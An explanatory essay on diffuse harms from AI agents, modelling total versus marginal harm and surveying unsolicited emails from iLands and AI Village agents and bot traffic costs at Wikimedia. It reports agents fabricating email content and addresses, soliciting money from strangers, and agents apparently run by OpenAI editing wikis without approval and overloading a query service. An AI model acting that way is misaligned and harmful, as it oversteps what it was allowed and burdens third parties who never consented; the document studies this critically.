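# Diffuse harms from AI agents: acts that are negligible singly and costly in total

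## What is a diffuse harm, and how do negligible acts add up?

A diffuse harm is negligible per act, or per victim, but significant when summed over many acts. Exhaust fumes from traffic make people ill, for example, though no single car journey does. AI agents are a newer source of diffuse harm. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as email, a browser, a phone line or a booking form, with little step-by-step direction. With an agent, small acts towards other people take very little effort.

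Suppose someone who is moving house asks an agent for quotes, and the agent emails ten removal firms. Each firm gets one polite, genuine enquiry, and one of them may get the job. If a million people do the same in one season, the firms receive ten million emails, of which at most a million can lead to work. If a quote takes ten minutes to prepare, the firms together spend at least 100 minutes quoting for every job they win. Customers who wrote their own emails might have contacted only three firms, which would have reduced that minimum to 30 minutes. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the worked examples below.) The firms can absorb the extra time, raise their prices or stop answering, and the last two also hurt customers who never used an agent.

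The person moving house is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The removal firms are third parties, meaning anyone other than the principal who is affected by the agent's acts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic's Claude models should behave, makes a similar distinction. A model acts for its principals but should still give weight to the interests of others, such as the other side in a negotiation. The provider is the company that serves the model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The operator is the business or person that builds and runs agents on that model, such as the maker of a house-moving app. A fleet is all the agents that one provider or operator serves at a given time.

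Economists call the firms' wasted time an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that nobody compensates the people who bear the cost and that market prices do not reflect it. Most definitions share these two conditions, although there is no standard wording. Many externalities from AI agents fall on a commons, a shared resource that anyone can draw on and that overuse degrades, such as attention, server capacity, or open appointment slots.

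A diffuse harm differs from a single serious harm to one identifiable victim. If an agent sends a patient's medical file to a stranger, anyone who reads the log of that run can find the bad act. In the removal errand, nothing malfunctioned, nobody meant any harm, and no log contains a bad act. Askell and colleagues list the severity of a harm and its breadth as separate considerations, and the harm from ten million enquiries comes almost entirely from its breadth. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because many tiny acts can affect the same victim. Fifty thousand agents checking one campsite's web page for a free weekend could knock a two-person business offline. That still counts as diffuse here because each page load is negligible, even though the victim is identifiable.

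### Total, average and marginal harm

H(n) is the total harm that n acts of one kind do to third parties over some period, with H(0) = 0. The average harm is H(n)/n. The marginal harm, which is the amount the last act adds, is H(n) − H(n−1). Some acts also benefit third parties, as a removal firm benefits from a job, but H leaves those benefits out. A full account would subtract them, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) acknowledges about its own treatment of agents' externalities.

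Average harm is the flat charge per act that would cover the damage, while marginal harm determines whether one more act is worth doing. If the act brings its principal a benefit b at a private cost c, it is worth doing for everyone together only when b exceeds c plus the marginal harm, but a principal left alone compares b only with c. The gap between average and marginal harm depends on the shape of H, and four shapes cover most of the cases that matter for agents.

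In the simplest case, total harm is *proportional* to the number of acts, H(n) = hn. An unwanted email takes its recipient 30 seconds to open and delete, whether it is the first that day or the fiftieth. Ten million such emails take up about 83,000 hours, roughly 50 years of one person's full-time work. Average and marginal harm are both 30 seconds, so we can safely extrapolate from a small sample.

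With a *threshold*, H is zero until use crosses a limit. Suppose a museum's ticket site can answer 1,000 requests a minute, and one more takes it down for an hour, losing the museum $500 in sales. At exactly 1,001 requests, the average harm is about 50 cents and the marginal harm is the full $500. At 1,500 requests, the total harm is still $500, but the marginal harm of each request is zero because the site would still fail without it. Each principal could then truthfully say that their own request made no difference. That excuse is weaker in advance, when nobody knows the total. If the number of other requests is equally likely to be anything from 501 to 1,500, a new request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that takes the site down, so its expected harm is 50 cents. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studies agents that share a resource with this kind of limit. In each round,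 every request succeeds if demand is at or below a capacity C, and above C the system is overloaded and requesting incurs a penalty.

*Congestion* means that each act does more harm as use rises. Imagine a clinic's phone line on which every call adds one second to the wait of every other call that morning. The total wait for n calls is then H(n) = n(n−1) seconds. This comes to 2¾ hours for 100 calls and about 11 hours for 200, so doubling the use quadruples the harm. At 200 calls the average wait is 199 seconds, but the marginal harm is 398 seconds, because the last caller waits 199 seconds and adds one second to each of the 199 other waits. A human caller bears half of that harm and may hang up. An agent can wait on hold with almost no burden to its principal, which removes the only part of the harm that would have discouraged the call.

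The fourth shape is *depletion*, in which acts run down a stock that recovers slowly. Suppose that people in a town answer 60 of every 100 calls from unknown numbers, that each 1,000 automated calls lower this rate by two points, and that a tenth of the remaining loss is recovered each month. A burst of 10,000 calls lowers the rate to 40. If the calls then stop, recovering half the loss takes about seven months. A steady 1,000 calls a month does more harm in the long run, because it pushes the rate towards 40 and keeps it there. H now depends on when the acts happen as well as how many there are, and the marginal harm of a call includes the calls that people fail to answer in later months, some of them from a hospital with test results.

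Real cases mix the shapes. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents whose individually reasonable requests together exceed what a shared system can supply. In one set-up, five agents share a budget of 20 units. There is no throttling within the budget, but beyond it throttling grows quadratically, so the set-up combines a threshold with congestion. Such mixtures make early measurements unreliable. A trial of a museum-booking agent with a few hundred users would find no harm, and scaling that result up ten-thousandfold would still predict none.

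### Why people overuse a commons, and why they often don't

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) described a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain and bears only a fraction of the overgrazing, so every herdsman keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. The reasoning is sound for an open pasture like this one, but it applies to fewer situations than the title suggests, and Hardin himself later wrote of an "unmanaged commons" in an entry for Econlib, an online economics library. *Revisiting the Commons*, a review by Ostrom, Burger and colleagues published in Science in 1999, drew on three decades of field and laboratory research to conclude that such tragedies are "real, but not inevitable". One of its cases is a grassland that crosses three countries. Mongolia let herders keep their traditional group arrangements, and about a tenth of its part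 had degraded. About three-quarters had degraded in the Russian part, under state collectives, and more than a third in the Chinese part, where the state first ran collectives and later divided the land among households. The countries differ in more than property rules, so the comparison is only suggestive, but in experiments, too, people who can talk, punish one another and make rules do much better than Hardin's model predicts. Ostrom also looked for design principles that long-lived arrangements share. The review includes the World Wide Web among the resources open to this kind of overuse.

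This kind of self-management depends on users knowing who else is using the resource. The review finds that people who can identify one another are more likely than strangers to develop trust, reputations and norms of restraint. A million agents writing to removal firms on behalf of a million people who don't know one another start with none of these. Restraint by one party may not help much either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which applies the commons argument to agents, warns that an agent built to respect a shared resource will soon lose out to others that take more, and that agents that see others taking too much may take more themselves.

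### What changes when agents do it

People already send speculative enquiries and refresh booking pages, but mostly the tedium limits how often they do it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, an economic analysis of agents in markets, point out that an agent can solicit and compare many quotes in parallel at a far lower marginal cost than a person, which lowers the bar for what is "worth doing". So n grows both because an agent can contact ten firms per errand instead of three and because people delegate errands that nobody would have bothered with before. In the earlier comparison, c falls towards zero, so a principal who looks only at b and c will ask for acts whose benefit is tiny. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also expect easily produced, customised job applications to flood employers and make good candidates harder to pick out. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025)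 leaves open whether such easy searching could generate enough congestion to cancel its own gains.

Besides finding it tedious, most people feel awkward about asking a tenth firm for unpaid work or phoning the same receptionist for the fourth time in a day. An agent has no such restraint unless somebody builds one in. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, September 2026) describes a long email that an agent called Kudzu sent to the newsroom of 404 Media. The email disputed one of the site's articles and explained that the agent had earned nothing after its creator had spent $147.17 on computing. A person in that position might have written the email too, but would probably have hesitated before sending it.

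Agents also don't need sleep. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027 and runs many such negotiations at once. Even a short errand can generate more activity when an agent does it than when a person does. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reports that, according to platforms, an agent answering one user's query may cause 20 times the web traffic of a human user. The platforms have an interest in the matter, and the figure does not come from a controlled measurement.

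The last difference is that many agents are copies of one model. A thousand people looking for a plumber will spread out because they remember different names and give up at different points, but a thousand copies given the same request may produce the same shortlist. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave groups of 50 GPT agents a choice of two roads. Adding one sentence, a warning that others might follow a routing tip, was enough to crowd them onto one road and leave the other nearly empty. Copies also share mistakes. Darapaneni and colleagues contrast a clerk who misreads a page and places one bad order with an agent that keeps placing them until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. Mixing different models does not always prevent these problems. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents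 can worsen collective outcomes*, found that when a shared resource was scarce, diversity among the models made dangerous overload more likely. The Ezaki and Johnson results both come from small, artificial games, so it is hard to predict from them which effect would be stronger in a real booking system.

Copies of a model behave alike because they share the same trained parameters, and much of the training that shapes those parameters relies on judgements of single outputs. A developer first trains a model to predict text. The developer then has it produce two or more answers to the same request, and a human rater, or another AI model that applies written guidelines, picks the best. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives a score r(x, y) to an output y for a request x. A common method models the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂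 as σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and fits the scores to the raters' choices. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, then adjusts the original model so that its outputs score higher. For an agent, the output is often a whole run, including every email sent and page loaded, and the score may come from an automatic check that the task succeeded. Both kinds of score are per-interaction feedback, which means a score or preference given to one conversation or run, judged from its own record. For the removal errand, that record contains the user's request, ten emails, any replies and a summary of the quotes.

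## How much unwanted contact do AI agents cause, and who bears the cost?

The ten million enquiries to removal firms were hypothetical, but agents have begun to email strangers in noticeable numbers. The best-documented case is iLands, a platform where people create AI agents and leave them to run largely on their own. PawLogic's July 2026 press release, *iLands launches*, presented it as an economic network that agents and humans share.

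Agents on iLands have to earn their own computing budget. Each holds a balance of tokens, here a unit of account, which it spends whenever it thinks, replies or makes something. According to a post on X by the founder, Kaixin Tang, about 1,000 tokens pay for $1 of computing, a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and more than 27,000 agents were spending an average of about 230 tokens a day each. At that rate the starting balance lasts 13 to 43 days, after which an agent that has earned nothing goes dormant. One $20 sale would keep an average agent running for almost three more months, so it can write to many strangers to make a single sale and still earn more than it spends.

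By the end of August two agents, one of them from iLands, had emailed the founder of DB Pro, a database tool, after finding the product mentioned in a discussion thread with more than a thousand comments. Journalists were soon getting similar emails. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists offers to fact-check an article for $20, point out small problems in out-of-print maps and describe what is visible on street-view images. Three more emails arrived in the few hours it took to write the article. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the freelance writer Ernie Smith reported getting more than a dozen in three days. They offered, for around $25, the kind of research that Smith does for a living. Some emails also appealed to pity. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes one from an agent called Yun, which reported no orders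 in 26 days and had a profile picture that looked like a child.

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness and welfare, reported the largest count, telling Koebler that iLands agents had sent roughly 40 emails in about a week, starting on 9 September. Some arrived within half an hour of each other. Nearly all began by mentioning Sebo's research, and most asked for money, either as a donation or in return for work.

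Tang apologised to Sebo on X, writing that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails but that the burden on recipients was just as real. iLands had by then added an unsubscribe option, and Koebler confirmed that recipients could use it to refuse all iLands emails at once. Tang said three further measures were under review: deduplication across agents, so that many of them do not contact the same person; limits on how many messages can go out in a given period; and controls that let a recipient stop further contact.

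Nobody outside the company can check the statement about orchestration, but it is plausible, because agents could have sent the emails without an organiser. Any agent with a shrinking budget that looks for someone who might pay to discuss AI minds will find Sebo. If each of the 40 emails came from a different agent, about one agent in 675 sent one. The company still bears some responsibility, because it designed the budget that made agents look for paying strangers and let them use email to do it.

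iLands has grown a great deal since. Its homepage, iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network*, gave 77,508 active agents on 23 October, almost three times the earlier figure. It is unclear whether the company has introduced any of the three measures under review. Among the 20 agents that the homepage features are two whose cold emails paid off. One called Pip wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin and got a paid commission. Another, Zack Addy, wrote to the philosopher Toby Ord and became the first agent in the company's records with verified dollar earnings. A third entry praises a songwriting agent for opening a public storefront instead of emailing strangers, so the company's message to its users is mixed.

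### The AI Village emails

An earlier and much smaller case shows in more detail how agents come to send such emails, because the organisers publish the agents' transcripts. AI Village, run by the non-profit Sage, has given a group of agents computers, a group chat and a series of open-ended goals since April 2025. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) quotes the organisers' report that four Claude models sent about 300 emails to NGOs and game journalists within two weeks in autumn 2025. Most of the emails contained factual errors or fabrications. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so most of the emails presumably reached nobody.

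On Christmas Day 2025, a group of AI agents had the goal of doing random acts of kindness. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, chose to thank famous programmers and emailed Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Rob Pike within half an hour. It found an address for Pike, who co-created the programming language Go, by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. Pike responded with a furious public post about machines thanking him for his decades of arguing for simpler software. Another agent, running on GPT-5.2, thanked an educational non-profit called the Carpentries and added that no reply was necessary.

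Willison thought the organisers had drawn the wrong lesson from the autumn emails. Agents can be expected to make mistakes, Willison argued, and the organisers were at fault for letting them send unsolicited email to people outside the experiment without human review. Willison believed that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that the project needed email accounts to find out how well agents handle real tasks, such as running a merchandise shop. But the organisers had changed the agents' prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited email, and Binksmith conceded that they should probably have done so sooner. Willison at first thought it would be better to take away the accounts, then realised that an agent with a browser could sign up for free webmail.

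Binksmith also guessed, probably correctly, that the emails had wasted very little time. If all 300 of the autumn emails had arrived and each had taken 20 seconds to read, the total would have been 100 minutes. Pike was clearly not angry about losing 20 seconds, so total reading time leaves out part of the harm. Anthropic also received some of the blame, although it had no part in the experiment. Willison saw several people complain that the company was sending these emails, because they carried the name of its model.

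### What a polite email costs

At the scale of iLands, reading time adds up. If each of 27,000 agents sends one email a week, and each email takes 20 seconds to read and delete, recipients lose 150 hours a week, nearly the working time of four full-time employees. Agents write to people who are easy to find and seem relevant. If all the emails go to 1,000 well-known people, each gets 27 a week, whereas hardly anyone would ever see one if they were spread evenly over everyone with an inbox. As in the removal errand, no single agent has misbehaved, and a limit of one email per agent per week would not have stopped any of the emails. Google's *Email sender guidelines* impose stricter rules on a sender at 5,000 emails a day to Gmail accounts, but the whole fleet sends fewer than 4,000 a day. At the same rate per agent, October's 77,508 agents would take up about 430 hours of reading time a week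 and send 78 emails a week to each of the 1,000 people.

Even so, 27 emails take only nine minutes to read. The full burden on those 1,000 people is probably greater, because each email is an interruption, some need a second look to tell whether a person wrote them, and important messages become easier to miss.

Unwanted pitches from agents also harm other senders. According to IFLScience's *iLands* (2026), the site gets occasional pitches from freelancers and members of the public, and the agents' pitches now arrive in the same inbox. An editor who starts to skim will also skim the human pitches. A freelancer like Smith faces this in addition to the competition for the work itself.

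Ordinary spam provides a baseline for comparing these costs with what senders gain. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants who advertised through them took in about $200 million. Spam cost other people about $100 for every dollar it earned. If anything, this ratio is too low, because the cost estimate covers only the United States, while the revenue is worldwide and before expenses.

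No one has published the figures needed for a similar estimate for agents, but it is possible to work out what it would depend on. If recipients' time is worth $25 an hour, a 20-second email costs its recipient about 14 cents. By Tang's figures, an average iLands agent uses about 23 cents of computing a day, so an agent that sends two emails a day costs other people more than it costs to run. Whether the emails are worth sending for everyone together then depends on how often they succeed. If a successful pitch earns $25, one sale for every 180 emails would bring in as much as the recipients lose, and one sale for every 18,000 would be as wasteful as Rao and Reiley's spam. (This ignores the cost of doing the work and any benefit to the buyer beyond the price.)

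The little evidence available suggests that sales are rare. One of the emails Koebler lists had a subject line about agents selling and almost nobody buying, although that email was itself a pitch. The iLands homepage lists dollar earnings for five featured agents, totaling $275. At 14 cents each, fewer than 2,000 emails would cost recipients that much, and the example sender produces that many in about half a day. The comparison could be off in either direction, because other agents have also earned money and not all of the $275 came from emailing strangers.

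### Why better emails can cost more

These sums all assume 20 seconds per email, and a more skilful email may take longer. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* describes one received on 8 September from an iLands agent that signed itself Christopher. It was about Caveat, a self-hosted publishing tool then presented as an alternative to the newsletter service Substack. The agent argued that Caveat's real competitors were other self-hosted and independent tools, named three of them, and offered a memo of two to three pages within 72 hours. It disclosed that it was an AI and told Kgomo that "no is a complete answer".

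Kgomo points out that an irrelevant pitch is easy to reject, but a plausible criticism of one's own project takes some thought. If many senders can write at that level, every message might deserve some attention, and no recipient has time for them all. Suppose a generic advert takes three seconds to delete and a well-tailored pitch takes a minute to consider. The 27,000 weekly emails would then take 22.5 hours to handle if they were generic and 450 hours if they were tailored.

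A relevant pitch is sometimes useful, as when Shevlin paid for Pip's work. Among human senders, though, a specific, well-informed opening was a fairly good sign that the sender had made some effort and had a reason to write to this person in particular. It is a much weaker sign when a model can produce such an opening for anybody with almost no effort. In May, Sloan (2026) reported in *Laying it on thick* a sharp increase in promotional emails that seemed to come from a prompt to find 500 people and write each of them a customised message. Many linked the sender's project to obscure parts of the recipient's work. Sloan considers them worse than an identical mailing to everyone, because the personal interest in them is fake.

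Tailoring also makes it harder to say whether these emails are spam. According to Kgomo, Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and its senders, defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, however useful its content might be. A recipient can tell from one message whether it was unsolicited, but not whether it was sent in bulk. Kgomo could not have known from Christopher's email whether it was the only one or one of thousands. The answer also depends on whether the emails are counted by agent or by operator. If they are counted by agent, Sebo may have received 40 separate letters, whereas counting by operator makes those letters part of one very large mailing. Counting by operator better reflects Sebo's experience, but it requires deciding whether thousands of differently worded emails that nobody planned as a campaign can make up one mailing.

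emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, a commentary from the email industry on the AI Village case, proposes a different test: an email is almost certainly spam if no human made a decision about whether to send it. This would catch the note to Pike even if it had been the only one. But it would arguably let through the promotional emails that Sloan describes, since a person did decide to send those, all 500 at once. For diffuse harm the Spamhaus definition is more useful, because it at least makes the total count for something.

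### What nobody has counted

The total number of unsolicited messages that agents send is unknown, even roughly. The reports come from people who received enough emails to complain, and several of them had a publication to complain in. Their experiences differ widely. Sebo's count works out at about 40 a week, while the Futurism newsroom, where Tangermann works, had received somewhat more than a dozen in six weeks. Counts for one person can be loose too. As favour_ilands (2026), in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*, pointed out, Smith's article mentions half a dozen emails in two days, over a dozen in three days, and a batch of screenshots that all came from the past three hours. These can all be true, but they imply very different rates. (The critic is, by its own account, an iLands agent.)

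Kgomo notes that claims about scale would need delivery records and a defined observation period. An operator could supply both for its own fleet. The live counters on the iLands homepage show 5,210 agents that have acted on X and about 3.3 million posts and other items, but they don't include emails. The reports also contain almost nothing about recipients who were pleased to hear from an agent, or who deleted the email and forgot about it.

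Figures from iLands would still miss agents that run elsewhere. The security expert Bruce Schneier received an email from a sender claiming to be a Claude instance with a server, $4.75 in a digital wallet and 24 hours to turn that into $10. The sender also claimed, in text reproduced in Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, to have set up its own mail server. If so, no platform would have a record of the message. Fast Company Middle East's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* reports that Shevlin had already heard from a different agent, built at Stanford, in February 2026. The emails that Sloan describes appear to come from people's ordinary accounts, and if an agent wrote one without disclosing it, the recipient can only guess from the style. Sending is also getting easier. AgentMail, which sells inboxes for agents, cites the "restrictive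 rate and sending limits" of services such as Gmail as one reason it exists.

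## What do agents' page requests cost the websites that answer them?

An agent that compares prices or looks up a fact has to load web pages, and each page uses a little computing power and bandwidth that the site's owner pays for. Websites were serving automated programs, or bots, long before AI agents existed, so it is hard to separate the cost of agents from the cost of every other visitor that isn't a person. Four kinds of bot matter here:

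- *Training crawlers* copy pages in bulk so that a company can train a model on them.
- *Search crawlers* copy pages to build an index, which then sends some human visitors back to the site.
- *Fetchers* load a few pages at the moment a user asks a chatbot a question.
- *Site-operating agents* click, search, log in and fill in forms as a person would.

Traffic from fetchers and site-operating agents grows with the number of tasks people delegate to them. Traffic from training crawlers depends more on how many companies are building models and how often they want fresh data. Most published figures either cover training crawlers or count all bots together. The figures are still useful for thinking about agents, because a server does the same work for a page whoever requests it.

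### Why rarely read pages cost more to serve

The best-documented case is Wikimedia, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reported that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. Most of the growth came from programs copying pictures from Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million free files, to train AI models. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. If that traffic consists of page views, a bot's page view is about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be among the most expensive.

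The reason is caching, which means keeping copies of pages close to the people who read them. The Wikimedia Foundation has two primary data centres and five caching centres, according to Petrillo and Müller's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*. A reader's request goes first to a nearby centre, which sends its copy of the article if it has one. Otherwise the request goes on to a primary data centre, which looks up the page and sends it back, and the nearby centre keeps a copy for the next reader. Copies that nobody has asked for in a while drop out of the cache.

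Suppose producing a page from scratch takes 100 milliseconds of server work and sending a stored copy takes 1 millisecond. If 1,000 people in one region read the same popular article, the servers produce it once and send 999 copies, which takes about 1.1 seconds. A crawler that reads 1,000 obscure articles once each, with no stored copies available, causes 100 seconds of work, or 91 times as much for the same number of page views.

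Fetchers probably fall in between, since people ask chatbots about both famous and obscure subjects. Caching helps least with site-operating agents, because a site usually has to generate search results or shopping basket contents afresh each time. Logging in can also make requests less likely to hit the cache, so Wikimedia used to advise bots against it. Tweed (2026), in *New global API rate limits*, reversed that advice so that the foundation could tell who was making the requests, and expected little effect on the servers.

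Extra traffic can also do harm by using up spare capacity. When former president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his Wikipedia article got more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers handled well. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and some users had to wait for pages to load. The viewers caused the surge, but Mueller and colleagues point out that scrapers (programs that copy content from websites) had left less room for it.

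This is a threshold of the kind described earlier. For example, if a connection can carry 240 units of traffic and its everyday load is 100, a surge of another 100 goes unnoticed. If scrapers raise the everyday load to 150, the same surge brings the total to 250 and the connection fills. The extra 50 units would have looked harmless on every ordinary day before the surge.

### What Wikimedia's newer figures measure

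Later accounts often describe the 50% figure as a rise in all bandwidth, although the original covers only media files. The foundation was still citing the figure in October 2026. MediaWiki, its site about the software behind Wikipedia, repeats the 35% and 65% figures on an undated page that sets out work for 2025–26. Newer figures measure different things. Tweed wrote in March that about 33% of requests to Wikimedia's APIs, the channels through which programs ask for data directly, came from software that didn't identify itself. In July the New York Times, as quoted by Copyhype (2026), reported that bots associated with AI training made up nearly a third of Wikimedia's most bandwidth-intensive traffic. That share isn't directly comparable with the older 65%, which covers all bots and counts requests that reach the core data centres.

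None of these figures isolates agents, and the 65% may leave many of them out. Wikimedia noticed the imbalance because only a fraction of the expensive traffic ran JavaScript, the code a page sends to the browser to run. This is a reasonable test for simple crawlers, but an agent that works through a real browser also runs JavaScript, so the test would probably have classed it as human. Some scrapers also deliberately pass for people. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that apparently human visits jumped in May and June 2025, with many coming from Brazil, and that the foundation reclassified much of the increase as bot traffic after updating its detection system.

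Traffic figures also leave out staff time. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026) lists a target for Wikimedia's reliability engineers to spend 50% less time fighting scrapers. Another target is to keep some capacity in reserve for popular media. That capacity ran short after Carter's death.

### How much one more request slows down the others

The burden a request places on a site also depends on how busy the site is at the time. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random (as a Poisson process) at an average rate of λ a second, and a single server handles them one at a time. Service times are random and exponentially distributed, and the server can finish an average of μ requests a second. As long as λ is below μ, the mean response time, including the wait, is 1/(μ − λ) seconds.

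Multiplying this by λ gives λ/(μ − λ), the total time taken by all the requests that arrive in one second. The derivative of that total, μ/(μ − λ)², is what one more request adds. Part of this is the new request's own response time, and subtracting it leaves λ/(μ − λ)², which is the delay that the request imposes on everyone else. For a server with a capacity of 100 requests a second, the results are:

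| Arrivals per second | Mean response time | Delay that one more request adds for others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 0.1 ms |
| 50 | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| 90 | 100 ms | 900 ms |
| 99 | 1 second | 99 seconds |

At 50 arrivals a second, a new request delays the others by a total equal to the time it takes itself. At 99 arrivals a second, an identical request delays them by 99 times the time it takes itself. As with the clinic's phone line, people may give up on a slow site, while agents can wait or try again.

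Real sites have many servers and cut off requests that take too long, so past a certain load, requests fail instead of getting slower. Requests to the Wikidata Query Service, which answers detailed questions from Wikimedia's free database of facts, failed this way in May 2026. Caching is unlikely to help such a service much, because people can phrase so many different questions.

According to the engineers' log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), scrapers overloaded the database on 7 May, and queries from many users began to time out. The database then started rejecting requests, including those from Wikimedia's own program for updating it. As its data went stale, a safety mechanism began slowing requests to the main Wikidata site too. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), the outage lasted just under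 four days. At the peak, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers were answering from data more than 20 hours old.

The engineers found one of the scrapers responsible only on the fourth day. They had based their first rate limits on a sample of one in every 128 requests across all Wikimedia projects, and that scraper wasn't in it. A visitor that sends 1,000 heavy queries an hour would appear in such a sample only about eight times an hour, among a huge number of ordinary page views. Once the engineers found the scraper in the full logs and limited it, the rate of time-outs went back to normal.

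Novaknown reports that the rate limits also caught legitimate users and that Wikimedia later lifted the limits. When scrapers took down the same service in January, an emergency block shut out someone whose program made two requests an hour.

### Did agents cause the outage?

In October 2026 Wikimedia announced that agents it believed OpenAI had operated were among the visitors that spring. According to the statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the agents had made millions of API requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the query service, and this traffic "may have contributed" to the outage. They had also edited wiki pages without approval and tried to use a note-taking tool to fetch data from other websites. Because the same agents were crawling in bulk, looking things up and operating the site,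 the four kinds of bot are harder to tell apart in practice.

News coverage made the link sound firmer than that. In Tuoi Tre News' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI's rogue agents possibly tied to data service disruption* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Wikimedia said the agents' visits seemed to have triggered the disruption. OpenAI replied that it was working with the foundation to analyse the activity. In their report on the outage, the engineers blamed aggressive scrapers and didn't name OpenAI. Wikimedia has not said whether the scraper missing from the sample belonged to the company.

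These numbers aren't enough to tell whether the agents' queries caused the delay. Even 900,000 queries, all sent during those four days, would average fewer than three a second. That could bring down a service only if the queries were heavy, if they came in bursts, or if the service was already close to its limit. There is good reason to believe the service was close to its limit. Novaknown notes that it runs on Blazegraph, database software that its developers abandoned in 2018, and Wikimedia's plan for 2026–27 includes replacing it. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) describes an earlier overload in which engineers' usual tools at first showed no blatantly abusive traffic. On such a service, the agents' queries could have caused much of the delay even if they were a small part of the load.

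Smaller sites reach their limits sooner and rarely have a team of engineers to read the logs. readprocessor, in *AI crawlers are making even the most generous websites miserable*, describes how heavy traffic from OpenAI's crawlers took down the online shop of Triplegangers, a company that sells 3D models. Open-source software projects have also had slowdowns, crashes and higher bandwidth bills. These cases mostly involve crawlers, but agents can also request a single page repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. A server can easily handle that many requests for a well-cached page, but may struggle if it has to rebuild the page each time.

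### How much of the web's traffic comes from agents?

The traffic figure that got the most attention in 2026 came from Cloudflare, which delivers and protects millions of websites. It showed that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June (Fortune, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) attributed almost the same share to "agentic bots", but the figure covers automated requests of every kind. In its review of 2025, Cloudflare put Googlebot, Google's main crawler, at 4.5% of webpage requests and other AI bots at 4.2%. If bots made about half of all webpage requests that year, most bot requests came from neither group. AI's share may well have grown since then, but it would have had to grow several times over for AI agents to make more requests than humans.

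The overall share of bots also depends on what is counted. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) used Cloudflare's data too, and found that bots made only about 35% of web requests in the third quarter of 2026. This figure is probably lower because a person's browser also requests all the images, scripts and fonts on a page, whereas many bots request only the text, so counting every request increases people's share of the total.

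Other companies see different parts of the web. Thales, a security firm, put bots at 53% in 2026 and thinks they overtook people in 2023. Akamai, which like Cloudflare delivers other companies' websites, put them at 42% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*. All three companies sell protection against bots, so they have a commercial interest in making the problem look large, although few others have enough data to measure it. Even a perfect count of requests would not give the cost, because a cached page and a heavy database query each count as one request.

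The number of requests an agent makes per completed task might be a more useful measure. Someone interviewed by IBM estimated that a research agent turns one search into about 20. *Bot web traffic has overtaken human web traffic, data shows*, an NBC News report reposted by intuitivefred888 (2026), suggests that a person might browse five websites before buying something, while an AI service might browse 5,000. Both are rough illustrations, and the multipliers they imply, 20 and 1,000, differ by a factor of 50.

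Travel sites are especially exposed to this, because they earn money from bookings but pay for every search. Suppose an agent looking for a cheap flight checks ten combinations of dates on each of 20 airlines' websites, once an hour for a week, and then books one ticket. That makes 1,680 searches per airline and 33,600 in total. If each search costs an airline a tenth of a cent, the airlines together spend $33.60 to sell one ticket, and 19 of them spend $1.68 each without making a sale. Caching can't save much of this, because the agent is checking for changes in prices and seats. A person would rarely search this often, and an agent wouldn't need to if the airlines offered to notify it when the price fell.

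### Visits that bots replace and crawling that nobody needs

Some automated traffic replaces human visits rather than adding to them. If a chatbot reads an article and answers the user's question, the user may never open the article. Marshall Miller of Wikimedia, quoted in FlowingData (2025), said that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from the same months of 2024, and attributed the decline to generative AI and social media.

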